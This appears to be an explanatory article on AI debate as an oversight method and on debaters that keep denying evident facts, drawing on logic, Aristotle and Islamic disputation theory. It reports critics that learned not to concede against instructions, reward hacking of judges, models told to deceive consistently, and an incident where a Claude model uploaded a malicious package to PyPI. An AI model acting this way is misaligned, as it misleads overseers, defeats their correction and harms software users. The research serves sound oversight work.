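# Stopping, concession and judging rules in AI debate when a model denies clear facts

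## How debate is used to oversee AI, and where denial enters

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two AI systems defend competing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which is right. Developers can use the verdict as a reward in training, so that a system learns to give answers that survive an opponent's criticism. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI.

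The method rests on the assumption that an honest opponent can trace a false claim back to a small point the judge can check, and that the debater who made the claim then loses. If that debater simply denies the point, the rules must provide a way to end the argument and decide it against them.

### Why a weaker judge needs help

Training an AI system towards human goals requires someone who can tell good output from bad. For some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, people can show the system what to do and it learns by imitation. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, people cannot perform themselves but can recognise when done. In the hard cases, people cannot demonstrate the task and may also be unable to judge a finished answer, because its flaw is too subtle to spot.

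A second AI system could point out the flaw. But the judge may not be able to tell whether the alleged flaw is real, so someone has to criticise the criticism, and so on. In a debate, each side keeps attacking the other's last point until the judge has enough to decide. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a single move by AlphaZero, a far stronger program, is good, but can watch two copies of the program play the game out from that move and count the score at the end.

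### The 2018 game

The simplest version has two debaters, whom Irving and colleagues call Alice and Bob, and five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

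The judge also needs instructions in ordinary language. The 2018 example is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Nobody assigns the sides in this version, so a debater never has to defend an answer it believes is false. The argument is needed only in training, so the trained system can stop after step 2 and give its answer.

A question about where to go on holiday shows how the statements work. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of attack and reply, which two strong opponents have chosen because it matters most, rather than a full list of each place's merits. This keeps debates short, but it also means that Alice loses if she drops Alaska halfway through and proposes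 Hawaii, since Bali was a good enough answer to her first proposal.

There is a mathematical argument that debate lets a limited judge settle harder questions than it could alone. In this argument, the judge is an algorithm H that returns true or false in time polynomial in the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle the class of problems called P. If one AI system, Alice, can give H a piece of evidence x to check, H can settle the larger class NP, where the question is whether some x makes H(q, x) true. If a second system, Bob, can reply with y, Alice wins only if she has an x for which H(q, x, y) is true for every y Bob can find, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve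 with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues treat these results only as analogies, and the analogy leaves out the effect that persistent denial can have on a judge. H computes its answer from the final position, so a losing debater gains nothing by protesting. Human judges can tire or start to doubt themselves, and an AI judge can also give way to insistence.

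### The central claim and its standing

The whole proposal depends on what its creators call the central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, they hope that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. They also hope that ordinary training methods would find something close to that equilibrium, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

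"AI safety via debate" (2018) does not claim to prove that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It calls the question "empirical" in any given setting, and its own evidence was limited. In its one machine experiment, two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which acted as judge and saw only those pixels. With six pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them and the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When the liar could adapt its story as it went, accuracy fell to 74.4%. Even in this toy setting, honesty's advantage depended a good deal on making the liar commit to an answer.

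The claim may not hold in every debate. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early theoretical paper, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer in some debates, so it is important to know when debate tracks the truth. Amodei and Irving raised a more awkward possibility in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper. Human judges might decide badly even after the debaters have reduced the dispute to the simplest facts available, because they lack the ability or believe what they want to believe. A debater that denies a simple fact is relying on the judge to make this kind of error.

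In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) take the central claim of debate to mean that the best strategies for winning lead judges to good decisions, and that a debater does not do better by tricking judges, confusing them or prolonging the debate indefinitely. A debater who stubbornly denies clear facts would be trying to prolong the debate.

Researchers have since run debates before human and AI judges, with mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate made human judges more accurate but gave weaker AI judges no comparable gain in most settings. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit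 its judge's errors. Their evidence comes only from mathematics problems with known answers.

### Consultancy

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with a set-up that has no opponent, which Michael and colleagues call consultancy. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and the judge questions the consultant for as long as they like before deciding. Michael and colleagues assigned the answer at random, so the consultant defended the wrong one half the time. They also doubled the consultant's length limit so that the judge would read as much argument per round as in a debate.

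Consultancy was designed as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its output. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Consultancy makes that danger explicit by ordering the expert to mislead. It also resembles how people already use AI. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of the judge in a consultancy.

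Ordering an expert to defend a falsehood may make consultancy look worse than it needs to. For this reason, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used "open" consultancy, in which the model writes its own answer and then defends it. Their debates were also open, and the critic could agree with the answer it was reviewing. A debater that refuses to give up a false answer may only be obeying instructions if an experimenter assigned that answer, so the refusal is better evidence of how the debater behaves, or of what its training rewarded, when it chose the answer itself.

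### Cooperative multi-agent debate

Many papers use the word "debate" for discussion between models without a judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a language model each answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and writes a new one, and the process repeats, usually with three copies and two rounds. The aim is a common answer. There is no judge, and no copy gains anything if another is wrong. Other methods of this kind end with a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues also distinguish this kind of discussion from debate before a judge.

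Stubbornness has different effects in the two settings. Du and colleagues found their models rather agreeable, and prompts that made the models stick more firmly to their own solutions led to longer exchanges and better final answers. If copies of a model give up correct answers too readily, some stubbornness helps the group. In oversight debate, the two sides aren't trying to reach a shared answer. A judge decides between them, and a stubborn debater makes that harder. Results about when cooperating models agree are therefore weak evidence of whether a judge can deal with a debater who refuses to agree. From here on, "debate" means the version with a judge.

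### Nine primes or eight

A small example shows where denial enters. Alice and Bob are asked how many prime numbers there are up to 20. Alice says 9 and Bob says 8. Bob is right, because the primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Alice also counted the number 9, which is not prime.

A judge could count to 20 without help, but the example stands in for a range too large for anyone to go through. Irving and colleagues (2018) include counting primes in such a range among the cases they work out. Alice and Bob split the range repeatedly to narrow their disagreement to a final claim, which is the smallest claim still in dispute and the one the judge decides directly. In this example, the final claim is "9 is prime". Bob points out that 9 is 3 times 3. The judge can do that multiplication, so Bob's point is an evident fact, meaning a fact the judge can verify with the means the rules allow.

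Suppose Alice now replies that 9 is prime. Bob repeats the multiplication, and she repeats that 9 is prime. She offers no other definition of a prime and points out no error in the arithmetic. This is persistent denial, the repeated rejection of an evident fact without a new reason.

The 2018 paper describes more than one case similar to this one, but none that quite matches it. In one informal experiment, two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player points to the cat's green eye. The liar cannot admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. The honest player can use this new false claim against him, because grass would also show green above and below that spot, whereas Alice's reply about 9 gives Bob no new claim to use.

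In another passage, Irving and colleagues describe a debater that attacks a proof thousands of pages long by naming the lemma that contains the first mistake. They observe that this debater "cannot iteratively reject one statement after another", because it has already committed to where the first flaw is. This commitment stops a debater from raising a new objection every time the last one fails, but the debater can still keep repeating the same objection.

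The reward does not discourage Alice's denial either. Debate is a zero-sum game, so she is certain to lose if she admits that 9 is not prime. If she keeps denying it, she will probably still lose, but a judge who errs one time in fifty gives her a 2% chance of winning, and the 2018 rules add no penalty for trying. The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that models respond to this kind of incentive. One copy of a model solved a problem, another criticised the solution, and the critic's reward rose as the judge's votes for the solution fell. The critic's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. This shows a reward for winning overriding an explicit instruction to concede. However, the observation is qualitative, and it does not measure denial of plain facts, because some of the late critiques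 identified steps that the solver had skipped.

Whoever runs the debate between Alice and Bob therefore has to decide when the argument stops, what counts as conceding, and who wins. These questions are easy to confuse because a debater who behaves well can settle all three with one act. If Alice says "you are right, 9 is not prime", the argument is over, she has conceded, and Bob has won.

The 2018 paper describes two ways for a debate to end. The formal game ends when the debaters reach a limit on statements. The holiday example ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. Irving and colleagues deliberately do not let the debate end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge of the holiday question might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport. But Alice never has to resign, and if only the limit can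 stop her, the judge has to read every repetition until she reaches it.

The paper treats some conduct as a concession even when the debater admits nothing aloud. Switching to Hawaii is one example. In the photograph game, a player who hears a false claim about a pixel and does not reveal that pixel has in effect accepted the claim. Alice stays on the point and answers every time, so under these rules she has not conceded, and Bob cannot treat the question of 9 as settled. Even if she admitted that 9 is not prime, she might rescue her total by counting 15 instead, unless the rules hold her to the count she gave earlier for the numbers above 10.

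The judge can reach a verdict without Alice's agreement. A judge who multiplies 3 by 3 can rule for Bob while she is still objecting. But the judge may rely on something other than the multiplication, such as which debater seemed more certain or who spoke last. The instruction to reward the most useful true statement also does not cover what to do when one side flatly denies that the statement is true.

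## When refusing to accept a proof is a fault

Alice's refusal to admit that 9 is not prime looks plainly unreasonable, but people often have good reason to refuse a proof. A premise may be false, or a step may not follow. Rules that punished every refusal would also punish a debater who had found a real mistake.

### Four ways to refuse

Bob's argument about 9 has two premises, that a product of two smaller whole numbers is not prime and that 9 is 3 times 3. Alice could resist it, or the rest of Bob's case, in four ways:

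- She could deny a premise, for instance by claiming that "prime" has some other meaning in this question.
- She could grant both premises and deny that the conclusion follows from them.
- She could deny what anyone can see, by insisting that 3 times 3 is not 9.
- She could ask for proof of something Bob has not yet shown, such as his claim that there are exactly four primes between 10 and 20.

Alice is not at fault for asking Bob for a proof he hasn't given yet. She is most clearly at fault if she denies that 3 times 3 is 9, because Bob has no simpler fact to support it with. He can lay out nine counters in three rows of three, but if she denies what she sees, another argument won't help. Denying a premise or an inference can be fair or unfair, depending on what she and Bob have already settled and whether she can say what is wrong with it.

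Islamic scholars worked out detailed rules for telling fair refusals from unfair ones, in a discipline they called the art of discussion and disputation. Arif (2020), in *The Art of Debate in Islam*, translates a short handbook on it by the Ottoman scholar Taşköprüzade (d. 1561). A claimant defends a thesis and a questioner attacks it. The questioner may challenge any premise that is neither evidently true nor already conceded. The claimant must then argue for the premise, even if the questioner gave no reason for the challenge. If the questioner does give a reason and the claimant refutes it, the claimant must usually still prove the premise, since there may be other grounds for doubt.

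Taşköprüzade is stricter with a questioner who rejects the claimant's whole argument, and requires him to support the objection. Arif gives an example from a later Ottoman writer, Sāçaqlīzāde. A philosopher argues that the world is eternal because it is the effect of an eternal being, and every effect of an eternal being is eternal. The questioner replies that daily events are also effects of an eternal being, but are obviously not eternal. This counterexample gives the philosopher something to answer. If the questioner had only declared that the proof failed, Taşköprüzade would have called it mukabara, which Arif translates as obstinacy or arrogance.

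### What the Tortoise said

These rules assume that a person who rejects a conclusion will reject something that leads to it. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (*Mind*, 1895), a character accepts everything that leads to a conclusion but still does not accept the conclusion. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) write, in an introduction with the same title, that nobody published a reply to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, although philosophers of logic now consider it a classic.

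Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise suggests that they look at a small part of the first proposition in Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise describes two readers who do not accept Z. One agrees that Z would follow from A and B, but does not accept A and B. The other accepts A and B, but not that Z follows. Achilles thinks that both should give up Euclid and play football. He agrees, however, that neither is yet under any logical necessity to accept Z. The Tortoise then asks Achilles to treat it as the second reader and force it to accept Z. The argument goes like this:

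1. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, provided that he writes C in his notebook.
2. Achilles points out that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another "if" statement, and that someone might fail to see its truth. Achilles therefore asks it to grant D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It does so gladly.
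3. Achilles believes they have finished. The Tortoise asks what would happen if it accepted A, B, C and D and still refused Z. Achilles answers that Logic would take it by the throat and tell it that it had no choice. The Tortoise says that anything Logic tells it is worth writing down, and has him add E, that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.
4. Some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise has counted 1,001 steps and expects several million more.

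In every round, Achilles has a list of premises P₁ to Pₙ, and before accepting Z, the Tortoise wants him to add the statement "if P₁ to Pₙ are all true, then Z is true". Once added, that statement becomes premise Pₙ₊₁, and the Tortoise can ask for a new statement about the longer list.

The Tortoise never calls Z false or contradicts itself, and it concedes every premise Achilles asks for. The dialogue shows that no list of premises, however long, can make someone draw a conclusion, but it does not show that Z is doubtful. Z already followed from A and B, so Achilles did not strengthen the argument by adding C.

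### Where Achilles went wrong

One common diagnosis is that Achilles treats a rule of inference as a premise. The rule, modus ponens, allows someone who has "P" and "if P, then Q" to conclude "Q". Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* takes the lesson of the dialogue to be that a system of logic needs explicit rules for drawing conclusions as well as axioms. On this view, Achilles could have declined to write down any more premises and told the Tortoise that the rules already let it conclude Z. This would stop the list from growing, but the Tortoise could still acknowledge the rule and not use it.

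The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in the fan-written Fandom entry *What the tortoise said to achilles*, argued that learning to infer is "learning to do something", and that no set of further rules can fully describe how to apply a rule properly. Gilbert Ryle made a related argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), that if people had to consider a rule before every intelligent act, they would never act. If Winch is right, the Tortoise lacks an ability or is declining to use it, and no extra sentence in the notebook could make up for that. It also becomes doubtful that the Tortoise accepts C at all, since anyone who accepts "if A and B, then Z" and also accepts A and B would normally go on to accept Z.

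Achilles also conceded too much early on, when he agreed that a reader who does not see that Z follows is under no logical necessity to accept it. Z follows from A and B whether or not the reader sees it. A person who accepts A and B is committed to Z, though a beginner may have a good excuse for not noticing. Anyone else who reads the notebook can work out what the Tortoise is committed to without its agreement.

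Philosophers have not settled on one of these answers. According to the Fandom entry, Isashiki Takahiro (1999) reviewed the earlier attempts, concluded that they had all failed and proposed another. The answers explain why the Tortoise ought to say Z, but none of them would make it do so.

### Aristotle's reply to people who deny first principles

Aristotle defends the principle of non-contradiction against a more radical opponent in Book IV of the *Metaphysics*. Under this principle, the same attribute cannot both belong and not belong to the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. Lear explains in *Proof by refutation* why anyone who denied it was an embarrassment to Aristotle. Aristotle held that people grasp first principles by insight and cannot prove them, yet Heraclitus appeared to reject the most basic one.

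Aristotle does not try to prove the principle, because a proof has to start from something more certain than its conclusion, and he thinks nothing is more certain than this. If people had to prove everything, each proof would need another before it, and they would never prove anything. He says that people demand such a proof because they lack education.

What he does is ask the opponent to say something. It need not be a claim that anything is true, because the opponent might object that this assumes the point at issue. It only has to be a word that means something both to the speaker and to someone else. His example is "man", which he takes for the sake of argument to mean "two-footed animal". The argument then has three steps:

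1. The word may have several meanings, as long as their number is limited, because each could have a word of its own. A word with infinitely many meanings would have no meaning at all.
2. If "man" means something definite, "being a man" cannot mean the same as "not being a man".
3. So if it is true to call something a man, it must be a two-footed animal, and it cannot at the same time fail to be one.

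The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* points out that Aristotle is arguing against someone who thinks anything at all can both be so and not be so. One exception refutes that view, and the opponent supplies it by saying something meaningful. If the opponent won't speak, Aristotle says he is no better than a vegetable and sees no point in arguing with him.

Aristotle also looks at what his opponents do. An opponent who thinks he ought to walk to Megara sets off instead of staying at home, and he does not walk into a well on the way. He evidently thinks falling in is worse than not falling in, whatever he says about contradictions.

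Both arguments may prove less than Aristotle wanted. The argument about meaning may show only that people have to think in line with the principle to speak, not that it is true of the world. The argument about conduct may show only that people act as if they believed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Aristotle's behalf that the sceptic must then explain how this "as-if belief" differs from real belief, which isn't easy.

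Alice is not denying the principle of non-contradiction, so Aristotle's argument does not refute her directly. His method still works, because Bob can ask her what she means by "prime". If she gives the usual definition, Bob can use it against her claim. If she gives a different one, they were only disagreeing about what the word means. If she gives none, she has not made a claim that anyone could assess.

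Aristotle also thought that people who are sincerely puzzled need a different response from people who argue for the sake of arguing. The first group may be puzzled, for instance, because they see one thing turn into its opposite, and a teacher can help them by addressing what they think. With the second group, one can only answer the words they use. Aristotle doubted that they would ever be satisfied, because they ask someone to show that they contradict themselves while maintaining that contradictions can be true.

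### "There is no disputing with one who denies the principles"

Later writers turned this thought into a Latin maxim, *contra principia negantem non est disputandum* ("there is no disputing with someone who denies the principles"). Parts of Aristotle's *Metaphysics* come close to the idea, but the words are not his. The medieval philosopher Duns Scotus applied the maxim to people who deny "commonly accepted" principles. In the seventeenth century, the English lawyer Edward Coke used it to explain that a legal maxim is a proposition everyone must grant without proof or argument.

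Two people do need some common ground to settle an argument. But the maxim does not specify which principles they must share, and a debater can apply the word "principle" to whatever the opponent has just denied. In *Daemonologie* (1597), King James VI of Scotland invoked the maxim against someone who denied that witches exist. When a political opponent appealed to it, Lenin objected that everything depended on how the "principles" were formulated. Karl Popper rejected the maxim itself because he thought it expressed a relativist view that people with different basic assumptions cannot discuss them rationally.

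### Mukabara and "invincible ignorance"

Mukabara usually means denying what is evident in order not to yield. Islamic scholars defined it in several ways, many of which depend on the speaker's motive. According to Arif, al-Jurjani's *Book of Definitions* gives two meanings: disputing a scholarly question to silence the opponent rather than to show the truth, and rejecting the truth while knowing it to be valid.

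Other scholars thought a desire to win was a separate fault. The Arabic Lexicon's entry *المكابرة* collects three dictionary definitions, one of which agrees with al-Jurjani about silencing the opponent. The other two apply the word to people who want neither to find the truth nor to win, and one of these gives hiding one's ignorance as an example. Al-Qadi (2025) uses the word in much the same way in *The Art of Debate in the Qur'an*, a translation of a 1961 article. He describes someone who keeps talking after the other side's argument has left him without an answer, because he wants to look learned.

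A person who rejects a sound proof may be lying, embarrassed or confused, and may say the same thing in each case, so the motive is hard to establish from the outside. Taşköprüzade's rule avoids this difficulty because it depends only on whether the questioner supported the rejection. It therefore applies to a confused person as well as a dishonest one. That would be unfair as a judgement of character, but it is fairer as a rule of debate, because in both cases the claimant has received no objection to answer.

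Modern textbooks on reasoning describe a similar idea, the invincible ignorance fallacy. W. Ward Fearnside and William Holther's *Fallacy* (1959) was one of the first books to use the term in this sense. People commit the fallacy when they refuse to believe an argument whatever the evidence. They may repeat their own claim, or dismiss objections as "excuses" or "anecdotal" without showing why. The name comes from Catholic theology, where it refers, much more kindly, to people who have never had the chance to hear the Christian message.

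"Fallacy" is an odd word for this behaviour, because a fallacy is a mistake in reasoning and these people have stopped offering any reasoning. The behaviour is close to mukabara as Taşköprüzade understood it, and it need not meet al-Jurjani's second condition, that the speaker knows the truth. But Taşköprüzade also explained which premises a person may fairly challenge. The textbook label includes no such test, so a debater can use it to dismiss any unconvinced opponent's objections without answering them.

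Refusing a conclusion is a fault when a person has granted the premises or can check them, can check that the conclusion follows, and keeps rejecting it without saying what is wrong with the argument. It does not matter how many people agree with that person or why they refuse.

### Three hard cases

Suppose mathematicians accept a long proof, one colleague rejects it, and ten years later somebody finds an error on page 40. If she had pointed to that step and explained why it failed, she was not at fault, even if everyone else disagreed with her. Aristotle reports the argument that if everyone were mad except two or three people, the sane ones would be thought mad. He did not accept the relativism that others drew from this argument, but it is a good reason not to decide who is right by majority opinion.

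The case is harder if she only kept repeating that the proof was wrong. She was not denying anything evident, because the step did not follow. Taşköprüzade's rule would still count against her, since she gave no support for rejecting the proof, and her colleagues had no way of telling her from a crank. She could have protected herself by asking them to explain page 40, because a request for proof is fair until someone has shown that the step is sound. But people who are sure that a step is obvious may treat even that request as obstinacy, and they will sometimes be wrong.

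People may also disagree because they have seen different things. One traveller reads on a printed timetable that a train leaves at nine, while another has a message from the railway saying it now leaves at ten. Neither is obstinate for rejecting the other's conclusion before they have compared what they know. Aristotle discusses a similar conflict within one person, who touches a single object with two crossed fingers and feels two objects but sees one. He resolves it by saying how the object appears, to which sense and under what conditions. The second traveller should likewise say where her information comes from. If she has lost the message, a judge may reasonably trust the timetable, and she then loses the argument although she has done nothing wrong.

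The hardest case is what philosophers call deep disagreement, in which the parties dispute what counts as evidence. King James offered the doubter Scripture, daily experience and confessions as proof that witches exist. A sceptic might answer that a confession does not show that witchcraft is real. He would be rejecting a standard of evidence, not denying something he could see. Anyone who quoted the maxim at him would be assuming that the king's standard was right.

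Aristotle faced a version of this problem when his opponents asked who should judge which people are healthy, and so whose perceptions to trust. He thought they were not serious, because nobody in Libya who imagines one night that he is in Athens sets off for the concert hall. His reply works well against doubts that nobody acts on, but is much weaker against people who live by a different standard, as both King James and his sceptic might have done.

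The parties can avoid some of this trouble by agreeing beforehand on what will count as evidence. If Alice accepts multiplication as a test and then rejects its result, she has broken the agreement, and an onlooker can call this a fault without settling any deeper question. If the parties never agreed on a test, the judge has to choose one, and the loser can fairly complain that nobody has shown that it is the right one.

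## How often AI models hold to false claims against clear evidence

A language model debating as Alice might insist that 9 is prime for several reasons. It may have learned something false or out of date. It may be following an instruction to defend its answer. It may be overconfident in its own calculations, or its training may have rewarded it for not giving way. The judge sees the same claim in every case, but each cause needs a different remedy. Showing the model that 3 × 3 = 9 may correct a mistake, but it won't help if the model already has the right answer and is rewarded for denying it.

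An experimenter can often separate these causes by changing one thing and asking again. A denial that comes from old or missing knowledge should end once the model has read a current source. A model that is only defending an assigned side will argue the opposite when it is assigned the other side. An overconfident model will still rate its false answer as nearly certain when asked in private with nothing to gain. A model that misleads people for some benefit should tell the truth once the benefit is gone. This last test can fail, though, because a model that learned in training never to back down may keep denying the fact even when no reward is left.

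### When a model "knows" that a claim is false

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that a model makes and believes to be false. The definition does not require an intention to deceive, and it excludes statements that are true but misleading. Formally, a model's final response r contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement s for which Bel_M(¬s | C) holds. This means that the model M believes s is false, given the context C, which is everything before r, including the model's own reasoning.

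Nobody can look up what a model believes, so Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three kinds of evidence:

- The context C contains clear evidence of the fact, such as the output of a tool that states it.
- The model gives the true answer when the experimenter removes some pressure or incentive and changes as little else as possible.
- The model did well on training data that it could not have predicted without learning the fact. Well-known facts fall under this heading.

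They call a falsehood "contextual" when the first kind of evidence establishes it, because anyone can then identify it from the transcript alone. If Alice denies in a debate with Bob that 3 times 3 is 9, her denial is contextual when the transcript includes a calculator's output for 3 times 3. If the transcript includes only Bob's word, the third kind of evidence would establish the falsehood instead, since any competent model has learned that much arithmetic.

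This definition suits debate because, like Taşköprüzade's rule about unsupported rejections, it doesn't require anyone to discover the speaker's motive. But it makes "knowing" partly a matter of stipulation, because a model's denial counts as a knowing falsehood even if the model misread clear evidence in its context or decided that the evidence was fake.

### Wrong dates and missed news

The best-known denials by deployed models concern the date and recent events. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, it would not accept that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pre-training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. It accused Karpathy of trickery and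 gaslighting, but accepted the date and apologised once it could look up current information, as one would expect if outdated knowledge was the cause.

Users had similar trouble with the previous version. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user found that the model gave the right date in the Gemini web app but kept giving the year as 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. According to a reply, models in the app have tools for finding the date. In another thread, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user described a coding agent that made up web links and then gave reasons for treating 2026 as the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user working links. These are individual complaints, so we can't tell from them how common the problem was.

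The most serious case concerned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by US forces on 3 January 2026. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked the free default versions of several chatbots about it, and Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. The AI search service Perplexity also rejected the claim and suggested that any such reports came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The chatbots from Anthropic and Google did not make this mistake, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

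Wired attributed the errors to old training data, which for the version of ChatGPT it used ended in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that the system had not started a search the first time. Perplexity's spokesman told Wired that its system erred because it had flagged the question as likely fraud and therefore spent less computing power on it.

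ChatGPT wrongly denied that Maduro had been captured, but it had not read the news reports, and the question mentioned his capture without offering any evidence. It treated its lack of information as proof that the event had not happened. A debater with no access to current sources could make the same error about a recent fact, and its opponent could correct it by showing it a news report.

That remedy has limits. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of when models' knowledge ends, warns that a model with a search tool may not recognise that a question depends on the date, or may retrieve incomplete results. An overseer also cannot safely rely on the model's own account of how recent its knowledge is, because some models state a cutoff that is too early and also invent events from long after their training ended.

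A model may also read current evidence and not believe it. The forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes the reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro produced in early 2026 when its searches returned recent news. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model noted that the results mentioned a second Trump term and suspected "alternate reality or satire", but then gave the right name. On another question, it supposed that someone was testing how it handled invented future events. According to the post, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but wasted a lot of effort first. The doubt mostly stayed in the reasoning, so a judge who saw only the answer would have missed it.

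Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated several 2026 cybersecurity incidents in which Claude had affected real systems. It found that Claude "tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence" that it was on the real internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had such evidence but still went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic calls the problem biased reasoning and considers these cases more serious than those it had described before. Claude was carrying out a task rather than debating, but a debater that treated evidence the same way would be hard to correct with more evidence.

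### Debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured confidence in a setting closer to Alice's. They ran 60 debates on six policy motions, each between two different models from a pool of ten. Each model was assigned a side and gave an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. In each round, both models wrote their speeches at the same time, with access to all speeches from earlier rounds. After each speech, the model privately estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 and explained its reasoning.

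Because only one side can win, the two chances should add up to about 100% and average 50%. Prasad and Nguyen also ran three sets of 60 debates in which a model faced a copy of itself, so neither side had an advantage in ability. The table gives the average stated chance of winning after each speech, and how often both sides ended above 75%.

| Debaters | Opening | Rebuttal | Final speech | Both above 75% |
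|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies that could see each other's stated chances | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

The starting figures are too high, but the rise is more telling. One debater may have good reason to grow more confident during a debate, but the average of the two sides should still be 50%, and it rose in all four settings. In 61.7% of the 240 debates, both sides put their chances of winning above 50%. Human debaters also overrate themselves. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which American college debaters put their chances at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

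Some of the stated confidence may have been bluff. When a model gave a number in its private reasoning, that number differed from its stated chance of winning 9.4% of the time in debates between different models, and 20.4% of the time when the opponent could see the stated chance. But most of the numbers matched, so bluffing is unlikely to be the main explanation. Prompting models to think through why the opponent might win limited the rise in confidence to about 3 points over the debate.

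The study did not count denials of evident facts. It tested competitive debate rather than debate for oversight, and its motions had no correct answer for a judge to find. A model can also expect to win without believing its side is true. The AI judges often disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate, so it was impossible to tell which debaters were right to be confident. The ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, are now several generations old.

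Prasad and Nguyen's result bears on resignation, which ended the holiday debate in the 2018 proposal. A debater that puts its chance of winning at 83% after the last speech has no reason to resign, even if it is sincere. In Kenton and colleagues' oversight debates, the reward for winning probably explains why critics came to concede less often. Prasad and Nguyen did no training, so their result suggests that debaters may tend not to concede even before they are rewarded for holding out.

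### Models told to deceive

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, tested whether models can keep a false story going. They instructed the models to deceive, so the experiment measures obedience and skill, and says little about what models do unprompted. The test had 600 items, split equally between trivia, translation and arithmetic:

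1. The researchers told a model to mislead the user and to do so consistently through the conversation.
2. They asked a question and counted the answer as deceptive only if the same model, without the instruction, could answer correctly.
3. If it deceived, they gave it an unrelated task as a distraction.
4. They then asked about the first topic again, in other words or with a question that built on the false answer.
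5. If it deceived a second time, they checked whether the second falsehood fitted the first.

GPT-4o deceived in about 42% of cases when the instruction came from the user and in 53% when it was in the system prompt, the hidden text that sets up a conversation. Among only the cases where it deceived on both questions, its two answers were consistent up to 87.61% of the time.

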